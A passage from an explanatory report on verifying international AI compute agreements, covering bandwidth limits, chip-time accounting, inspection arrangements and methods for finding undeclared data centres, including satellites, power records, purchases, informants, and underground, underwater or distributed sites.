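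Suppose each group can send 10 megabytes a second, which is plenty for text. A full update to a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours to leave the group, and ordinary training needs one after every step. Inspectors would have to check the cables and the speed limit, but would not need to see any code. A site that openly trains large models couldn't accept this limit, so it suits only sites that say they only run inference.

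The limit fails if developers learn to train well over slow links. If an operator could compress its updates a hundredfold, each would take about 17 minutes to send, and the operator could also let each group work alone for hours between updates. It isn't clear how well these methods would work for the largest models.

Inspectors could make secret training harder by regularly erasing the chips' memory, which would destroy any progress a group had not yet sent out. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports that a provable wipe takes about 24 hours on a GB200, a recent Nvidia system, mostly because its disks are slow. Amodo estimates that wiping the system without disks would take 43 minutes, or about 3% of its time if done daily.

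### Accounting for all the chip time

Inspectors can combine these checks by adding up the chip time. The 100,000 H100s in the example provide 876 million chip-hours a year. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 35 million, or 4% of that. If inspectors can verify how more than 96% of the year's chip-hours were used, the rest is too little for such a run.

Inspectors need a much more precise account of chip use at larger sites. At a site with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, the same run would take only 0.3% of the year, so inspectors would have to explain 99.7% of the chip time.

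An operator could cheat by overstating how long its declared work takes. If its chips run at 40% of their rated speed and it claims 30%, the declared work fills only three-quarters of the time booked for it. Re-running the jobs would confirm that the results are correct but might not reveal the spare time. Baker and colleagues therefore describe estimating the best speed a site could reach on a given job, and how much power the job should use, as an open problem.

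### How soon could inspectors use these methods?

The table gives rough judgements on what each method could expose and how ready it is.

| Method | What it could expose | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and sealing chips | The site's layout and size | Usable almost at once, given access |
| Location checks | The rough location of each chip | Feasible, but a state could probably copy the keys |
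| Re-running samples | Models, code and customers' data, if the checking computers leak | Pilot on one rack; less ready for training |
| Power monitoring | When the site is busy and with what kind of work | Laboratory test on one chip, and simulations |
| Limiting links | The site's wiring | Small changes to existing equipment, but little tested |
| Accounting for chip time | The operator's total workload and efficiency | Depends on the other methods |

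In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules about the computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also thought that most methods needed years of research. But they were more optimistic about verifying an agreement that had to start soon, because inspectors with generous access to data centres could do without much of the technology.

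Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could eventually check compliance on its own. Three are technical: security features built into chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that operators could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but their effectiveness depends on how loyal the staff are and how well they lie.

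The three reports disagree about which sites matter. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months. Harack and colleagues cautiously assume that developers will be able to train a model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover those too. Scher and Thiergart also worry about developers combining several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each.

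Researchers also disagree about hardware. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a secure monitoring processor that attaches to existing chips in less than two years. Cankaya's draft recommends putting much less effort into processors that both rivals would have to trust. Scher and Thiergart doubted that power use would reliably identify training that a state was trying to hide. The 2026 results are more encouraging than they expected, but Kimpson did not test an operator that adapts its disguises to the detector.

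Money seems to be a smaller obstacle. The 80,000 Hours interview about Plan A puts the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, and the added cost at perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre. Cankaya's draft sets a target of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has built such a system at full scale, so these figures could easily be too low.

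Two companies are working on field tests. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on one rack of H200s, combining network taps with re-running. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project on 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. Lucid will try to verify where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they run. The institute will attack the system without showing Lucid its plans, and the results will be public even if they are bad.

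One of Lucid's targets is to estimate compute from power use to within 10%. This would be useful, but at a site with 100,000 H100s, a 10% error could hide the work of 10,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. Lucid also reports Amodo's assessment that the field's algorithms have improved a lot, but that its work on securing the computers that re-run jobs, installing taps reliably and guarding the sites is not on track.

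### Who should inspect?

Inspection is easiest for a government checking companies on its own territory, because it can order them to admit inspectors and a company has fewer ways to cheat than a state does. MIRI notes that some of the methods would be more than domestic rules need. But a government's assurances about its own companies would not convince a rival, and its inspections would be of little use to the public if it were helping to keep the project secret, as Kokotajlo fears.

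Two rivals inspecting each other would both be highly motivated to find cheating. Plan A uses a version of this, in which each country regulates its own companies and other countries verify what those companies do. To protect its secrets, each rival would want the other's inspection equipment to release little more than a yes or no. If the rivals disagreed about an alarm, there would be nobody to settle it.

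An international agency could settle disputes and carry out inspections for countries that lack the expertise. But it would employ people from many countries, any of whom might pass on what they learned. Both rivals would also have to trust it, and it might depend on national intelligence services for tips, as nuclear inspectors do.

A mixture of national, mutual and international inspection seems most practical. Governments could start by inspecting their own companies, which requires no treaty and would show which methods work. If rivals later reached an agreement, they could check each other's data centres with automated equipment. An international body could then run the third set of computers in Cankaya's design and investigate disputed alarms.

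The parties need to agree beforehand what happens after an alarm, whoever does the inspecting. Inspectors might first re-run more jobs, then interview staff and finally search the site, with a deadline for each step. Without deadlines, a dispute about one suspicious result could easily last a month, during which the operator of 100,000 H100s could complete two training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

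## Finding data centres that nobody has declared

Inspectors cannot use cameras, network taps or power meters to monitor a data centre they do not know about. To find one, they have to look for evidence such as heat, a large electricity load or invoices, or for people who know about the site. The difficulty depends mostly on the size of the site and whether its operator is trying to hide it.

### Satellite images

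A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outside or on the roof. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI also counts the cooling units and fans to estimate how much power the computers use. It expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

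Analysts seldom find a site from images alone, though. Epoch AI usually starts from a news report, a company announcement or a social media post. After its researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Images are also useful for checking claims. In April 2025 the builder of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days before the announcement shows that the foundations were unfinished.

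On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. This is impressive for a research group that relies mostly on public sources and started with only 13 American sites. But the figure is an unreliable estimate of the chance of finding a hidden site. Most of these operators weren't hiding, which biases it upwards, while Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, which biases it downwards.

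In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think satellites can reliably reveal sites down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. At smaller sites, the cooling equipment starts to look like that of an ordinary building.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | What else looks like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres | Little else, since only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
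| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single test, in which software by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but some large sites are hard to recognise even when nobody is hiding them. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

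Cost is a problem for researchers but not for governments. At $15 per square kilometre, the lowest commercial price that the Federation of American Scientists gives, imaging all of China once would cost about $140 million. Trained analysts would still have to interpret the images, and cloud would hide some of the places they wanted to see.

### Infrared images

Infrared sensors can show whether a site is running, which an ordinary photograph seldom can. SatVu (2025), which sells satellite heat images, published one of a large Texas data centre at 3.5-metre resolution, sharp enough to show which transformers and rooftop chillers were working. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* uses heat images to conclude that a 50-megawatt building was not operating, despite a reported start date of October 2025. Both companies chose their own examples and already knew where to look, so neither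 case shows how well infrared would find an unknown site.

The Texas site is also an example of a false alarm, because it belongs to a bitcoin mining company. Bitcoin miners fill large buildings with hot chips too, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. Coarser heat data would produce even more false alarms. The blogger Masley points out that buildings look hot in satellite measurements of surface temperature, whatever is inside them.

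An operator can evade infrared detection by sending the heat somewhere else. A site with 100,000 H100s gives off about 140 megawatts of heat. If the site pumped all of that heat into a river carrying 100 cubic metres of water a second, the river would warm by only about a third of a degree Celsius.

### Electricity records

Most businesses use much less electricity when they close for the night, but chips in a training run draw power around the clock. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses this difference to look for sites with only 16 H100s, the largest that could go unregistered under a draft treaty from MIRI. With cooling, such a site draws about 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American homes, so it would stand out on a household meter.

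Parshall looks for sites on business meters using the load factor, the average load divided by the peak. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while a training site's is close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings that average at least 50 kilowatts, six had a median monthly load factor above 0.9. In a model of the whole American building stock, about 7.5 buildings out of 492,000 did.

If the sample is representative, about 3,700 American buildings would raise false alarms, but only about eight would if the model is right. Inspectors could visit all of them in either case. However, Parshall's analysis covers only buildings, so it leaves out places such as pumping stations. Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about small sites, because cold stores and telephone exchanges also run day and night.

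Electricity companies already search for loads of this size. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at about 4,000 sites, each drawing roughly as much power as 16 H100s. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering parts of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80%. A data centre that paid its bills would not leave this mismatch, so inspectors would have to rely on its steady power use.

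An operator can avoid the search by generating its own electricity or by sharing a meter with a much larger user. A government also can't expect a rival's electricity companies to help it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that spies could get the grid data instead. Even so, searching grid data is much better suited to finding a private group at home than a state project abroad.

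### Purchases, permits and customs records

A site with 100,000 H100s would cost about $4.9 billion according to Epoch AI's cost model, with $3.3 billion spent on computing equipment and the rest on the building, land and power supply. The operator has to buy chips, transformers and chillers, and the sellers keep records. An order for transformers or chillers is weak evidence by itself, because a factory or hospital might buy the same models. But an order for enough transformers to supply 140 megawatts is worth investigating if the buyer has no obvious product.

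Permits can reveal a site before it is built. In the United States, data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include the address, the number of buildings and blueprints. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes a tracker of more than 500 planned American sites, although developers use holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, to hide their involvement for as long as they can. A state that wanted to hide a site could choose not to publish the permits.

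Customs records are better for detecting a surplus of chips in a country than for locating them. Wasil and colleagues propose looking for imports far above what a country's declared data centres need. The surplus could be dealers' stock or spare parts rather than chips in an undeclared data centre, and smugglers can keep their chips out of the records. A country that makes its own chips also needs fewer imports. The Horinger site, for instance, runs on Huawei's Ascend chips.

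Purchase records are also much more useful for finding one large site than many small ones, because a university buying 16 chips would not raise suspicion.

### People who know

An informant can reveal a site of any size, even one that satellites and meters would miss. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards like those of the American financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. Large rewards may also attract false reports, and an electrician who has worked at a secretive but legal data centre could easily mistake it for an illegal one.

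A government may stop its staff from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews. Baker and colleagues add that inconsistent answers in such interviews might reveal a violation. Staff can still keep a secret for a long time, as Biopreparat's staff did.

### Combining weak signals

Inspectors will usually have several pieces of weak evidence about a building. Suppose a country has 10,000 large industrial and commercial buildings, and five of them are secret AI data centres. The inspectors check each building for three signals. The numbers in this example are invented.

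| Signal | Secret data centres with it | Ordinary buildings with it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat electricity load day and night | 90% | 15% | 6 |
| Unusually warm roof at night | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Equipment bought through a shell company | 40% | 10% | 4 |

The likelihood ratio is the second column divided by the third. If the signals are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that a building is a secret data centre by each signal's likelihood ratio. Three signals together multiply the odds by 6 × 5 × 4, or 120. The odds start at only about 1 to 2,000, so they rise to about 1 to 17, which means a building with all three signals has about a 6% chance of being a secret data centre.

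On average, about 22 ordinary buildings and 1.35 of the five secret sites would have all three signals. The inspectors' list would have about 24 buildings, nearly all false alarms, and there would be a 21% chance that it included none of the secret sites. If they listed every building with at least two signals, they would find about four of the five secret sites, but the list would also include about 480 ordinary buildings.

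The signals may not be independent either. A cold store has a flat load and may also have warm cooling equipment on its roof. If half of the ordinary buildings with a flat load also had a warm roof, about 75 of them would have all three signals instead of 22.

Stronger evidence changes the result a lot. Suppose an informant has reported one of the original 24 buildings, and such reports are 50 times as likely for a secret data centre as for an ordinary building. The odds that this building is a secret data centre rise from 1:17 to about 3:1. Satellites and electricity records could therefore be most useful for deciding where to send inspectors or look for informants.

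### Underground and disguised sites

An operator could put its chips in a mine, generate its own power and pass off the digging as mining. The heat would still have to leave through air vents or water, and trucks would have to bring in the equipment. Seismic sensors could pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the sensors have to be nearby, so they are useful only for checking a site already under suspicion. Padding under the machines might also make the vibrations too weak to detect.

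Nobody seems to have publicly tested how well any of these methods would find an underground AI data centre. Western intelligence agencies found Iran's plant at Fordow, but nobody outside them knows how many similar sites they have missed. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Disguising a data centre as part of a factory might be easier still, because deliveries and staff would attract little attention. In Parshall's example, an operator completes a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two years, which takes about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. Parshall assumes that somebody would notice the extra power use unless the factory used at least five times as much power as the hidden chips. About fifty industrial sites in the United States are large enough, including refineries, steel mills and chip factories.

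American inspectors could visit fifty sites fairly quickly. But a country with more heavy industry, such as China, probably has more places to hide a data centre, and foreign inspectors would need permission to enter them. An operator could also split the chips into smaller groups. By the same rule, any building that draws an average of 128 kilowatts could hide 16 chips.

### Underwater sites

Cold seawater cools computers well, and a few companies already run or plan data centres on the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examine whether a state could hide 100,000 H100s there in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*. They estimate that the cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which an ordinary submarine power cable could easily supply. The chips would be held in 75 to 100 steel pods of 2 megawatts each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

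Maintenance is much harder. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would be interrupted about every half hour. Many repairs involve unplugging a connector or cleaning an optical cable by hand, which nobody can do in a sealed pod. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years and found that they failed only about an eighth as often as servers on land. But that pod contained no AI chips, and technicians couldn't repair the failed servers until they raised it. A state might get around this by installing many spare chips and links, but that would make the project much slower and more expensive.

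Satellites probably couldn't detect the heat from a running underwater cluster. At a depth of 35 metres, a current of about 0.17 metres per second would keep the warming at the surface below 0.3°C, within natural variation. In a calm lake, the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C, so an operator would avoid lakes. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers, but only within about 5 to 20 kilometres, so the microphones would usually have to be in the state's own territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency.

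Construction is therefore the best time to look. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay power cables of the right size. These ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that stops doing so. Few shipyards can build the pods. These checks would fail if the state finished the work before anyone started watching, although repair ships might reveal the site later. Teague and colleagues judge that underground or disguised sites on land are much easier ways to cheat.

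### Many small sites

An operator could also spread its chips over many small sites and train over slow links. Each site would train its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then send the others a compressed summary of the changes. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated how far an operator could get in two years using ordinary 100-megabit internet connections and no more than 16 H100-equivalents per site.

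| Training compute (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute for an equally good model in one data centre (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3×10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4×10²⁴ |
| 3.8×10²⁵ | 625 | $441 million | 1.2×10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1×10²⁵ |

The first column already allows for the compute the operator wastes because copies of the model drift apart. Rahman's design for the first row slightly exceeds its target. The last column is mostly lower because small sites have little memory, so the operator has to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient.

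This is a very poor way to catch up with the frontier. At the top end, the operator spends $3.8 billion on a model that 100,000 H100s in one place could train in about three days. But even the bottom end is a serious problem for a strict treaty. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and an operator could exceed that limit with two small sites and $1.6 million.

The operator benefits from older chips such as Nvidia's A100, which have a lot of memory for their speed. A site with 50 A100s stays below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents but has 4,000 gigabytes of memory. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore proposes also requiring operators to register any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. It reports that this memory limit would force a violator to use five times as many sites and would nearly double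 the cost. Rahman's later paper puts the extra cost at about 50%. The memory limit would matter less for the largest run in the table, because its cheapest design already uses 16 H100s per site.

More sites give inspectors more chances to find one. If they have a 1% chance of finding any particular site within a year, they have a 29% chance of finding at least one when the operator needs 34 sites, and an 82% chance when it needs 170. Technicians also have to visit the sites, and any technician might tell someone about them.

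Finding one site doesn't necessarily expose the rest. Sixteen chips would be legal by themselves, and Rahman notes that a regulator might be unable to prove they were part of a larger training run. Small sites can also be hidden behind the meters of larger buildings. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios, inspectors would need roughly 30,000 visits a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency makes, to be 95% sure of finding at least one such site in the United States.

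### Chips or buildings?

Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips would be more reliable than searching for buildings. The 5,000-chip sites they worry about would each draw only about 6 megawatts, making them too small for satellites to detect reliably. A search would also turn up many data centres that have nothing to do with AI, including some that run secret government networks. Chip factories are much easier to watch, since fewer than 20 are needed to make the world's AI chips.

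This works well for new chips but not for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect about a million to remain unaccounted for even after further work. Those chips would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000, though they probably don't all belong to one owner. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is.

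A registry that started today would therefore need searches to find many of the older chips. Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement would benefit from monitoring both chips and data centres. The missing chips should matter less over time, as they break down and newer chips outperform them, unless algorithms improve fast enough to offset this decline.

### Early and late signals

GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that large sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Inspectors could see many of the signs during that time.

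| Signal | When it appears |
|---|---|
| Orders for chips, transformers and cooling equipment | Often months or years before training |
| Permits and cleared land | At the start of construction |
| Foundations, steel frame and roof | During construction |
| Cooling units and substation | Shortly before the site opens |
| Waste heat, turning fans and a flat electricity load | Once the chips are running |
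| Reports from informants | At any time |

Inspectors who spot the early signs have time to act but can infer little about what the site is for, since a cleared field could become a warehouse. An operator that moves into an existing factory skips the most visible stages of construction, so there may be nothing to see from above until the cooling units arrive.

Signs that a data centre is operating can come too late to catch a training run in progress. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* used coloured traces left by turning fans in an image as part of its evidence that a building at Horinger was running. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 15 days, so a utility that checked its customers' loads once a month might notice the site only after the run had finished.

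Late signals are more useful for finding small sites, which take much longer to train a model. Parshall gives inspectors two years to find them, because a run that took longer would fall behind one that started later with better chips and methods. The longest run worth starting lasts 1/*g* years, where *g* is the combined yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, computing power per dollar and spending. Parshall assumes that under a strict treaty these would grow 50%, 6% and 3% a year, which makes *g* about 0.49. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year instead, the longest worthwhile run would last only about nine months, so inspectors would have to find the sites much sooner.
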